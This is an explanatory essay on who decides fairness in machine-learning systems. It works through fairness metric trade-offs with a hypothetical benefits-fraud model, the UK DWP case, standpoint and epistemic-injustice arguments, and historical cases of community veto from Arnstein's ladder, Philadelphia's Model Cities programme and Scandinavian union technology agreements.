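# Participatory Design and Community Veto over Data and Models in AI Fairness

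## Who decides what counts as fair in an AI system?

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use machine-learning models to score people. The models learn from records of past cases, and lenders or officials act on the scores by, for example, refusing a loan or holding up a payment. Algorithmic fairness is the field of research and practice concerned with whether such systems treat groups of people acceptably, such as women and men or citizens and migrants, and what to change when they do not. Most of its tools are statistical, but before anyone can compute a difference between groups, someone has to decide which groups to compare, which mistakes count as harm and how big a difference is too big. Chouldechova (2017) warned in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, one of the field's most mathematical papers, that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

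Developers, researchers and officials usually decide what counts as fair in an AI system. An alternative proposal would give a share of these decisions to the affected community, meaning the people whose data a system uses or whose lives its outputs change, whether or not they are organised. Following a single system from start to finish is the easiest way to see which decisions the community would share.

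### From data to deployment

Suppose a benefits agency pays advances to new claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment. Some applications are fraudulent or mistaken, so the agency builds a model that scores every application and sends those above a cut-off to an investigator, withholding payment in the meantime. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run something similar since around 2022 on advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the DWP model learned from past fraudulent claims and passes high-scoring requests to staff. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, so even a small difference in error rates affects many people.

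The hypothetical agency's choice of problem is already a judgment about fairness. It could have used the same records to try to predict which claimants receive less than the law entitles them to, or which will run out of food while they wait. A model that searches only for overpayment can make claimants lose time and money, but it can never get them more money.

Then the agency names the groups it will check. It can compare only groups that its records distinguish, so no audit will find a disability gap if nobody recorded disability. Those records may come from claimants' own reports, a clerk's judgment, or a statistical guess. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, found that self-reports are probably the most accurate but leave many blanks, while guesses fill the blanks but lose some accuracy. They also noted that corporate legal teams often advise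 against collecting such data.

The model also needs past applications labelled "irregular" or "sound". The agency can't be sure which were irregular, because it has only investigators' conclusions about the files they opened. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this kind of substitute measure a proxy, and their standard example is using arrests to measure crime. Suppose a fifth of applications are irregular among both migrants and citizens. If investigators opened every migrant's file and a random half of the citizens' files, and the agency counted unopened files as sound, its records will show irregularity rates of 20% for migrants and 10% for citizens. That difference comes from how many files investigators opened in each group, and collecting more records in the same way would reproduce it.

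### Choosing a metric

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, such as the gap between their error rates. For example, a model might screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 200 applications are irregular, and in group B, 100 are, so the groups' base rates are 20% and 10%. The model flags 320 people in group A, 160 of them wrongly. Since 800 people in the group had sound applications, its wrongful-flag rate (the share of people with sound applications who are flagged, also called the false positive rate) is 160 out of 800, or 20%. In group B, the model flags 160 people, 80 of them wrongly, so the rate is 80 out of 900, or just under 9%. An honest applicant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to have a payment delayed as one in group B.

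Claimants could reasonably call that unfair. The agency could answer, just as reasonably, that a flag means the same thing in both groups, because the model's precision, the share of flagged people who turn out to have an irregular application, is 50% in each. The miss rate, the share of irregular applications the model fails to flag, is also equal, at 20%. Suppose the agency now tries to satisfy the claimants as well.

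| What the agency equalises | Group | Irregular applications caught | Sound applications flagged | Wrongful-flag rate | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | A | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| | B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 9% | 50% | 20% |
| Wrongful-flag rate and miss rate | A | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 10% | 67% | 20% |
| | B | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 47% | 20% |
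| Wrongful-flag rate and precision | A | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| | B | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Equalising any two of the columns throws out the third. In the last arrangement the agency gets equal wrongful-flag rates and equal precision, but only by letting 60% of irregular applications through in one group and 10% in the other. Better engineering will not remove the conflict, short of a model that makes no mistakes. Chouldechova showed that the quantities obey an identity:

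wrongful-flag rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The number of irregular applications the model catches is the group's size times the base rate times (1 − miss rate). For each correct flag, the model makes (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones, so at 50% precision it makes one wrong flag for every correct one. The wrongful-flag rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people with sound applications. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their wrongful-flag rates must also differ.

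The field became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct, and the groups' different reoffending rates made it almost inevitable that they would occur together. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

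Adding more metrics does not settle what counts as fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that whenever two groups' data differ, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite checklist still violates some further criterion. Their standard is severe because it counts any difference between the groups, harmful or not, and they also showed that well-chosen additions to the list shrink the worst remaining violation. Somebody still has to decide where the list stops. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers a formal way out of the conflict between fairness criteria. Because people respond to incentives, an institution could set different stakes for each group until their base rates were equal. For a benefits agency, that might mean different penalties for the same offence, which many people would think worse than the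 gap it closes.

One sensible way to choose a fairness measure is by what a flag leads to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal miss rates may be what matters where a flag only triggers a second look, but equal wrongful-flag rates matter more where it leads to detention. The parties may not agree about which kind of flag they are dealing with, because an investigation that the agency considers a second look can be a penalty for someone who has no money for the week while they wait.

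### The acceptable gap and the decision to deploy

Some difference between groups will nearly always remain, so someone must set a tolerance. A common convention comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment discrimination law, which treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the rule's history. In the first arrangement in the table, 68% of group A and 84% of group B get through without a flag. If that is the favourable outcome, the ratio is 81% and the model passes, even though it flags group A at twice the rate of group B. Developers also commonly allow a difference of around ten percentage points. The model would fail that test on wrongful flags, where the groups' rates are eleven points apart.

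The last judgment is whether to use the model at all, and DWP provides an example of how an institution decides this. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that in February 2024 the department's analysts found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic they examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. In a later fairness assessment of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials considered the measured disparities alongside the scale of advances fraud, the safeguards around the model and the delay to payments. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate".

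That conclusion may be correct, since the scale of fraud is a legitimate consideration and a disparity in referrals does not by itself prove discrimination. But it did not follow from the statistics alone, and the department was judging its own tool. The official record of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* lists the owning team as the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service. According to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a citizens' rights watchdog, looked into concerns about nationality, sought assurance from DWP itself and took no further action. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing another model to select existing claims for review, with staff still making every decision.

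### Who holds the authority now

Epistemic authority is the standing to have one's judgment on a question accepted as knowledge. In fairness work, the question is what counts as fair, harmful or a correct category. This standing is separate from the formal power to decide, although the same people often hold both. A claimant may know why the model mistakes a shared flat for fraud, yet nobody treats her explanation as evidence. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) model a wrong of this kind as the amount by which a speaker's credibility falls short of her reliability. They point out that the usual audits of error rates were never designed to detect it. An agency could be satisfied with all its error rates and still accept no judgment but its own.

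Recent studies find that technical staff mostly decide what counts as fair. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Nine said technical and domain experts interpret fairness requirements, seven said cross-functional teams do, and only four said management does. Some teams consulted clients. Ten interviewees said the requirements were not officially documented, and one thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The sample is small and self-selected, but larger firms seem broadly similar. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, spoke in 2022 to 11 practitioners building recommender systems at seven big technology companies. These practitioners struggled to define fairness, find time for it and discuss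 it with legal and fairness teams.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training to make choices usually left to experts, including which features to check, which fairness metrics to use and how large a gap to tolerate. Thirty participants each spent nearly two hours with a credit-scoring model, and the researchers analysed the 26 who judged it by its outcomes. Experts working with the same dataset often check three features: age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose six on average, and 15 of them wanted to know whether the model discriminated based on having a registered telephone. Twenty used different metrics for different features. None chose demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups and is among the metrics experts use most. For several common pairings of feature and metric,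 they would tolerate average gaps of only about 3% to 6%.

These strict tolerances should carry somewhat less weight because nobody had to build or pay for a model that met them, most of the participants were in their twenties, and nine remarked on how much time and effort the metrics took to understand. Participants also answered as individuals and did not have to reach a decision as a community. Still, the experiment shows that people without technical training can make these choices, and that they may well choose differently from the experts who choose on their behalf.

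### Participatory design and the proposal to share power

Participatory design means designing a system with the people who will use it or be subject to it, and giving them some share in the decisions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted democracy in the workplace and helped unions negotiate over new technology. Large US corporations took up the method in the same decades because involving users made for better office products at lower cost, whether or not the participants gained anything from it.

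The same name still covers both purposes, and now covers others too. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, distinguishes community-based research, which seeks to shift decisions to the people most affected, from design work with users and from citizens' assemblies, which gather a representative sample of the public. For the invented agency, these would mean inviting claimants, investigators, or randomly chosen residents, respectively, and the three groups could easily disagree about the table above. In practice, projects invite the people who operate a system more often than the people it judges. A review of participatory projects, *RelAItionship Building* (2025), counts "decision users" as participants in 24 papers and "decision subjects" in 14.

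People invited to participate may also have no say in the choices that matter. In a manufacturing project described in *Participatory AI* (2025), workers took part but the researchers alone chose the technical methods. Birhane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to pursue aims it has already settled. This worry is much older than AI. The "ladder of participation", a 1969 scheme for ranking such exercises, was an early attempt to distinguish those that share power from those that only appear to.

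Beyond inviting people to workshops, the proposal would give the affected community some of the decisions about an AI system, from which problem it addresses to whether it is deployed. In its strongest form, it would let the community stop a use altogether. In a fraud-detection system, claimants who took over the choice of metric would also face the mathematical trade-offs, and would have to decide whether to accept more wrongful flags, lower precision or more missed fraud.

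Communities can have different degrees of power over an AI system. A community steers the system when its members help make a choice that is still open, for example by naming the groups an agency must compare. It contests a dataset, model or decision when its challenge leads to a review, whether or not it can stop what it challenged. It holds a veto when it has a recognised power to stop a specified use of data or a model, and the developer cannot override that power alone.

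## Why should affected people have authority over these judgments?

Arguments for giving affected people authority over fairness judgments usually appeal to their knowledge, their standing to define themselves, or what they stand to lose. Campaigners often treat these as one argument, but they support different powers. The argument from knowledge, the most popular of the three, does not by itself justify a veto.

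### What people subject to a system know

The argument from knowledge comes from standpoint theory, a body of work on how people's position in society affects what they can find out. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace it to Marx and his followers, who held that workers could see their own exploitation better than the owners who profited from it. Feminist scholars later extended the idea to women's unpaid work at home. Applied to an AI system, it goes roughly like this:

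1. What a person can easily find out depends partly on her position in society.
2. People subject to a system run into harms that its designers never meet.
3. Nobody can judge whether the system is fair without knowing about those harms.
4. So whoever makes the judgment should seek out what these people know and give it weight.

Affected people learn these things from experience, which takes no special powers of insight. Tilton and Toole point out that women notice more sexism than men do partly because more of it happens around them, and that someone who uses a mobility scooter learns which buildings she can get into. A benefits claimant likewise learns what a delayed payment does to a family.

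Designers who lack this kind of knowledge can set out to solve the wrong problem. According to an essay by Bondre, data scientists in Danish municipal job centres assumed they should profile individual jobseekers, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. But the caseworkers ran the service, and the unemployed people the model would have profiled might have named yet another problem.

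People can have relevant knowledge and still be ignored. The philosopher Miranda Fricker called this epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, and described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credit than she deserves, as when an investigator discounts a claimant's explanation because he thinks claimants lie. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their experience. If claimants have never heard of risk scoring, each may blame a late payment on her own mistake on the form, so nobody complains of a pattern. Quaresmini and colleagues add that a fraud-detection system can treat a group as untrustworthy by default, before any of its members has spoken.

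The argument looks weaker when someone has to judge a rate. In the earlier invented example, an agency's model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in group A and 9% in group B. Suppose a claimant from group A volunteers at an advice centre, where she meets people whose payments have stopped. Half of the flagged applicants in each group are honest, so she sees the same proportion of mistakes in both and concludes that the model treats the groups alike. She may notice more visitors from group A, but that could just mean that more of them applied. To find the disparity, she would also have to count the honest applicants the model didn't flag, who have no reason to visit the centre.

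A group can also be right about a harm and wrong about its cause. Suppose migrants correctly notice that the agency stops their payments more often, and they blame the nationality question on the form. The agency deletes the question, but little changes because the model learned from past investigations, which checked migrants more often than citizens, and it can still identify likely migrants from other answers, such as a short work history. The agency had good reason to believe the migrants about the harm and look for its cause, but the fix they asked for was the wrong one.

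Careful standpoint theorists can accept both cases. Tilton and Toole hold that a standpoint is something people achieve by comparing experiences and working out together what explains them, and that marginalised people can also get things wrong. Bondre makes the stronger claim that lived understanding is a form of expertise that technical credentials cannot "replace or override". This seems right about "replace" but wrong about "override", because a proper count of all applicants should override the volunteer's impression.

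The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how local experience and scientific expertise can work together. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recounts in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that within a month of the city's switch to a new water source in 2014, residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, with its fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the reported lead level within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents knew something was wrong, but they could not see or smell how much lead was in the water. They handed out sample kits to neighbours and worked with outside scientists, whose laboratories could show that the report was fraudulent. Their campaign eventually won a $600 million settlement and the replacement of lead pipes.

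### Measuring who gets believed

Quaresmini and colleagues have tried to make epistemic injustice measurable for auditors. They measure each kind of injustice as the size of the gap between an ideal condition, I\*, and the actual one, I, written |I\* − I|. For testimonial injustice, this is the shortfall of credibility relative to reliability mentioned earlier. For hermeneutical injustice, I\* is the set of concepts a society has for understanding an experience, and I is the part of that set a given person can access.

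They then use indices from economics to describe how unevenly people share goods like attention or credibility. The dissimilarity index, for example, measures how differently two groups are distributed, from 0 (perfect mixing) to 1 (complete separation). Suppose 80% of group A but only 30% of group B appear in a platform's prominent feed, and the rest appear in an obscure one. The shares differ by 50 percentage points in each feed, and half the sum of those differences gives an index of 0.5.

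Quaresmini and colleagues tried the indices on a simulated social platform with 100 agents in two equal groups. The platform periodically boosted the influence of either one group or 50 agents picked at random. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, but only the boost to one group substantially raised the dissimilarity index, because there the advantage followed group lines. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have missed the more worrying case. When the researchers applied the index to the agents' opinions, the same group boost lowered it, so the verdict depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to measure.

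Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on observable stand-ins for credibility, which may be poor. They also acknowledge that it doesn't capture what makes the treatment wrongful, and that they haven't yet extended it to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

To show that an agency believes claimants too little, an auditor must also know how often claimants are right. If she takes that rate from the investigators' own conclusions, the distrust she is trying to detect will look justified. The inequality indices conflict with standpoint theory because they score an even spread of attention as best, while the theory holds that some people deserve more attention on some questions. The simulation tracked attention and opinion among invented agents, so it can't show whether the method would identify a real claimant whom an agency wrongly disbelieves.

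### Deferring to whoever is in the room

In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams argue that outsiders should usually believe a member of a marginalised group who describes her experience as a member. In their example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner, without giving reasons, that marking an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien is harmful. The owner should believe this as long as the speaker knows more about the matter, the owner has no good reason to think the claim false, and the speaker's assurance merits trust. They also give a moral reason to defer, which is that dominant groups have long ignored such testimony and ignoring it again would compound the wrong.

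Táíwò's objection is about who gets asked. A journalist called Helen once offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and didn't grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she was imagining. He thinks that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone. Schools, immigration rules and employers filter people long before a meeting starts, and those who get to the meeting tend to differ from the rest of their group in the ways that got them there. Deferring to them can produce what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. A benefits agency that wants "a claimant" on its fairness board may well end up with someone who has free time, fluent English and support from a charity. She might press for a better appeals website, which wouldn't help the worst-off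 claimants if they have no internet access.

Táíwò grants that deference is often an improvement, since the person in the room may still know more than anyone else there. Pearlman and Williams could also reply that their duty covers only testimony about a speaker's own experience, so it would never have required Helen to defer to Táíwò about a childhood he didn't have. That reply saves the principle but helps less in practice, because an institution that wants a spokesperson has little incentive to ask whose experience it is hearing about.

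Tilton and Toole reject deference altogether. Someone who defers stops inquiring, so the restaurant owner takes down the mermaid but can't explain to a customer why it was harmful, and may not recognise the next harmful thing. Habitual deference also leaves marginalised people with all the work of getting things right. Tilton and Toole want outsiders to give marginalised people's testimony special weight, ask why the speaker believes it and keep investigating. This handles the migrants' complaint well, since the agency would take it seriously and still look for the true cause. Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms, as the people of Flint did, and make the people in them accountable to those outside. This leaves open how a divided community should choose its representatives.

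But an agency that gives testimony special weight still decides how much that testimony counts. It can listen carefully, ask good questions and then proceed with its original plan.

### Authority over what one is

On one subject a person's word seems to carry more than extra weight. Bettcher, in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, argued in 2009 that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. Turyn, in *Gender and First-Person Authority*, sets out her reasoning, which comes to something like this:

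1. People have the standing to settle certain things about themselves, including what they want and what gender they are.
2. This standing comes from their autonomy, so it doesn't depend on their always being right.
3. Anyone who overrides a person's sincere statement on such a matter takes over a decision that belongs to her.
4. So others should treat her as what she says she is.

Bettcher does not base this authority on superior self-knowledge, because people sometimes deceive themselves, and someone else could then know better. In her example, a man on a date with his partner is tapping his foot. The partner may ask whether he wants to go home, but if he says no, the partner is not entitled to correct him, whatever the partner privately believes.

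Turyn thinks a rule that covers only behaviour is too weak. A woman who believes that a non-binary acquaintance is really a man, but politely says "they" all evening, has behaved correctly and still seems to have done something wrong. Turyn concludes that people owe each other belief as well as good manners. By contrast, *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues that an unqualified duty never to reject someone's self-identification is implausibly strong, and proposes a weaker right to recognition for people who can defend their self-identification against challenges.

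Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, argues that people have real but not absolute authority over claims about their own gender. On her reading of Bettcher, a person who says "I am a woman" is taking on a category, much as someone who calls herself a philosopher takes on certain commitments. The claim can fail, but an outsider could show this only with detailed knowledge of the person's life, and seeking that knowledge would nearly always invade her privacy. Woollard's view still leaves room to doubt, for example, someone who claims to be trans after committing transphobic hate crimes.

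First-person authority is strong but narrow in fairness work. It applies directly to how an agency should record a claimant's gender, but it gives her no special authority on whether the model flags women more often than men. It also does not settle which label an auditor needs. If an investigator opens files because the names look foreign, a claimant born in the country is harmed by a label she would reject, and an audit that used only her own description would miss that harm.

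The authority also belongs to individuals, so it does not easily justify giving power to communities. If a trans organisation told one of its members what gender she was, it would commit the wrong that Bettcher describes.

### A stake in the outcome

People also claim a say simply because they will have to live with the result. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some share in making it. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, make a closely related case for AI:

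1. Self-determination requires that people have a share in the decisions that govern their lives.
2. Medicine, finance and the courts now rely on AI so heavily that people cannot opt out of it.
3. So people subject to an AI system should have a share in decisions about it.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks the arguments for participation in AI are too weak to outweigh its drawbacks. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions. He accepts those drawbacks where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or binds them into a cooperative scheme, but he denies that AI adds to any of these. A court, for example, coerces people whether or not it uses a risk score. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody can separate a tool from the society that uses it, and that the definition of "fair" built into a system influences how that system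 affects particular groups.

Their point about definitions is a good one. The point about opting out seems too broad, since people can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and few of them want a seat on its technical committees. For a benefits agency, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. The agency already has power over people who need its money for food, so by Himmelreich's own reasoning they should have a democratic say, although he might prefer that they have it through parliament rather than a design workshop.

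The harder problem is that affected people's interests conflict. If group A persuades the agency to equalise wrongful-flag rates while keeping the miss rate the same, the model will wrongly flag ten more people in group B. Those ten are affected too, and so are the taxpayers who fund the advances. If everyone affected has a share in the decision, no single group can decide alone. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that the number of affected people grows with a system's reach, from the patients of one medical tool to the whole world for ChatGPT, and they would involve representative groups rather than everybody.

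Consent is a stricter requirement than a share in the decision, because it lets a single person refuse. This works well for surgery, where one patient's refusal doesn't affect the others' treatment. But an agency can't set a separate error rate for each claimant, so if it needed everyone's consent, one refusal would stop the model for all of them. Consent to a shared system therefore has to be collective, meaning that a group gives or refuses it through its own procedure. Supporters of collective consent then have to explain why this group's refusal should bind everyone else the system affects.

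### From knowledge to veto

If affected people know most about a harm, others should listen to them and often believe them, but that knowledge alone doesn't give them the authority to stop a project. Surgeons usually know more medicine than their patients, yet that doesn't entitle them to operate when a patient refuses. Táíwò, writing about his own trauma, denies that it gives him a special right "to decide for a group". Bondre calls for communities to be able to halt a technology "based on their situated expertise", but doesn't explain why expertise would give them that authority.

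Pearlman and Williams come closer to bridging the gap because they separate believing testimony from acting on it. Someone may doubt a friend's account of past abuse because the friend has lied about such things before, but still owe her comfort and care in case it is true. Likewise, an agency might have a duty to suspend its model while it checks whether the model harms disabled claimants, even if it doubts that it does. But stronger reasons can override this duty, and the agency decides whether it has any. If affected people had a veto, the agency could no longer make that decision alone.

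A right might justify taking the decision away from the developer. If what a developer wants to use belongs to the people who refuse, they don't have to prove that they know best, just as a patient doesn't have to prove it to refuse treatment. However, the right covers only what is theirs. A community might withhold its own records on this basis, but it is not clear that it could stop a model that a developer had trained on other people's records.

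A broader veto can be justified when wrongly going ahead with a project would do a group grave or permanent harm and wrongly stopping it would do others little harm, even if the group's members sometimes misjudge the danger. The benefits model only partly meets these conditions. A wrongly delayed advance can leave someone without food, but switching the model off also does harm, especially if staff then check every application by hand and everyone waits longer.

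Past abuse gives people a reason to distrust how an institution weighs the evidence, as the department's doctored report did for Flint's residents. Birhane and colleagues describe an older case from tropical Africa in the 1920s, where British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs and used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. People with such a history have good reason to want a power that doesn't depend on the institution's good faith.

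An institution's bad record shows only that it should not judge its own case. A court or an independent regulator could judge it instead. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who object to the arbitrary power that developers hold over the people they affect, propose better regulation and outside audits alongside new forms of ownership. They also think real control would require being able to refuse a system altogether. Advocates of a community veto need to show either that courts and regulators share the institution's faults, or that the community has a right or bears a risk that no outsider should decide about on its behalf.

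## How does a veto differ from being consulted?

Consultation means asking people for their views while someone else keeps the right to decide. It can change a decision a great deal, but only if those views convince the decision-maker. People with a veto can block a decision without convincing anyone. Many arrangements fall between the two, such as a few seats on a board or a right to negotiate, and organisations tend to call all of them participation.

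### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known way of telling these arrangements apart comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. The American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation* traces the ranking to a technical bulletin that she and her colleagues wrote at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where she worked for a year. HUD ran Model Cities, a programme of the late 1960s that gave cities federal money to rebuild poor neighbourhoods and required "widespread citizen participation".

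| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Activities meant to correct their own attitudes |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, with no channel for a reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A hearing, with no assurance that anyone will act on it |
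| 5. Placation | Tokenism | An advisory role, while officials judge the advice |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Most of the seats, or a veto when negotiation fails |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full management of a programme |

Two of her cases show how much consultation can vary. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a grant proposal they had already written to 300 mostly hostile residents, and asked for a show of hands for or against a health clinic. In Denver, planners wanted to teach residents to avoid overpriced local shops. Residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead. Denver's residents got a much better plan, but they had no power to insist on it.

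Arnstein puts vetoes on two rungs of her ladder. She lists Philadelphia, whose residents had a veto, under partnership, but she also describes a citizen veto as a form of delegated power. Vetoes are hard to place on the ladder because it ranks power on a single scale, and a veto is only a power to refuse. Residents with five of eleven seats could propose plans and still lose every vote, while residents with a veto and no seats could stop any plan but not start one. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

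### Philadelphia's veto

In early 1967 Philadelphia applied for a Model Cities grant for the north of the city. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*, officials hadn't consulted any of the quarter of a million people who lived there. Arnstein writes that officials called a hasty meeting and asked community leaders to endorse the application, which ran to more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened to protest unless they had a couple of weeks to suggest changes. They came back with a new section on citizen participation, and the city sent it to Washington word for word.

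The new terms gave the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, five of the eleven seats on the programme's policy committee. It also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers and planners and $7 per meeting for citizen leaders. It could write its own plans, and it had a veto, because the city's Model Cities agency could not send any plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences.

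Federal law still gave the city council the final decision, so residents could hold a plan back but couldn't get one approved on their own. Arnstein reported that the residents thought their following was strong enough to deal with any late objections from the council.

By the time her article appeared in July 1969, the arrangement had collapsed. That spring the city had proposed that seven non-profit corporations run much of the programme, with the Area Wide Council choosing most of the directors of four of them. HUD objected that the plan relied too much on the residents and too little on the city, and worried about a conflict of interest because the same organisation would plan, evaluate and run the projects. On 9 June the city's administrator sent HUD a revised plan that let the council nominate at most a third of the directors, and stated that she had written it without the council's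 participation. HUD accepted this plan on 3 July and added that the council could choose no directors after the first year. The council's contract had expired on 30 June, and it refused to sign another on these terms. The city set up a new citizens' group instead.

The Area Wide Council sued, claiming a right to take part in planning and to be heard, but not a veto. In *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (1970), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that changes as basic as these required citizen participation, but stressed that "the issue is not citizen veto or even approval". After a lower court dismissed the case again, the Third Circuit ordered the city to reinstate the council and negotiate in good faith in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (1972). The order came too late to be of much use. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia calls the 1970 victory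 "pyrrhic" because the legal battle had left the council in ruins while the city carried on without it. It also blames the council's hardliners, who had lost public support by refusing to negotiate.

The residents had won their veto because the city needed their endorsement to get federal money. Once HUD wanted them to have a smaller role, they lost that leverage, and the written terms gave them little protection. The veto covered plans going to the city council, but the city sent the decisive changes to HUD. The veto also depended on a contract that the city could let expire. The court could enforce only the participation that the federal statute required.

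Richmond, California, went a step further than Philadelphia. Its city council agreed to a citizens' "counter-veto", though Arnstein found the terms ambiguous and nobody had tested them. A counter-veto might let residents block the council's changes to a plan, or it might let them revive a plan the council had rejected. The second power would be much greater, and it would have clashed with the federal rule that no plan could get money without the council's approval. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's *The Model Cities Program*, a comparison of eleven cities, put Richmond among four "parity" cities, where officials and residents shared the main planning decisions under rules they had settled early. That arrangement may be why the counter-veto was never tested in a serious dispute.

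### Union agreements on new technology

Anthony Kline, one of the Area Wide Council's lawyers, thought poor residents needed something like labour law. In *Citizen Participation in the Model Cities Program*, Kline and Le Gates (1971) argued that courts had made employers share power with unions and could use the Model Cities statute to make officials share it with residents.

The Scandinavian union projects that gave rise to participatory design began at about the same time. Bauhaus Dessau, a German design foundation, dates the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' project to 1971–73 and similar Swedish and Danish projects to later in the decade. The unions worked with researchers to learn how the new systems would affect their members' jobs, so that they could make their own proposals. According to teaching material from the University of Oslo (2022), Norwegian unions and employers first made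 agreements about computer systems, and these agreements later became part of the country's Working Environment Act.

These agreements gave workers a right to information and a place to negotiate, but usually no veto. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, examined the Danish version. An employer had to tell workers about planned changes and hear their response, and either side could call in an outside mediator. After that, the employer could introduce almost any technology within the law and the collective agreement. Workers couldn't strike over the technology because the agreement banned strikes while it was in force. German works councils have a stronger position because they can delay some monitoring software until a conciliation board rules.

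In the UTOPIA project, which Nordic graphic workers' unions set up in 1981, printers and researchers designed both a computer system for newspaper layout and a more democratic way of organising the work around it. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet tried the system and bought the technology, but its managers refused to adopt the new way of organising work, which the journalists' union also opposed.

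Kraft and Bansler concluded that two decades of such projects had done little to change daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Their conclusion started a debate among researchers. Local unions often lacked the time and knowledge to develop alternatives, and they tended to join a project after managers had made the important decisions. National unions were also reluctant to risk their good relations with employers.

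Researchers meanwhile became more interested in the design process. They built mock-ups and prototypes that helped users show what they knew about their work, and paid less attention to who had the power to decide. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, date the change to the mid-1990s, although Kraft and Bansler had already noticed it in 1992. The change suited companies that wanted better products, because they could learn from users without giving them the right to refuse the result.

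### Participation-washing

Decades before the term "participation-washing" existed, Arnstein described the use of participation as cover for plans already made. In one of her examples, officials asked a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year, without mentioning that the centre would only refer people to the same old agencies across town. The members signed and told their neighbours that they had participated.

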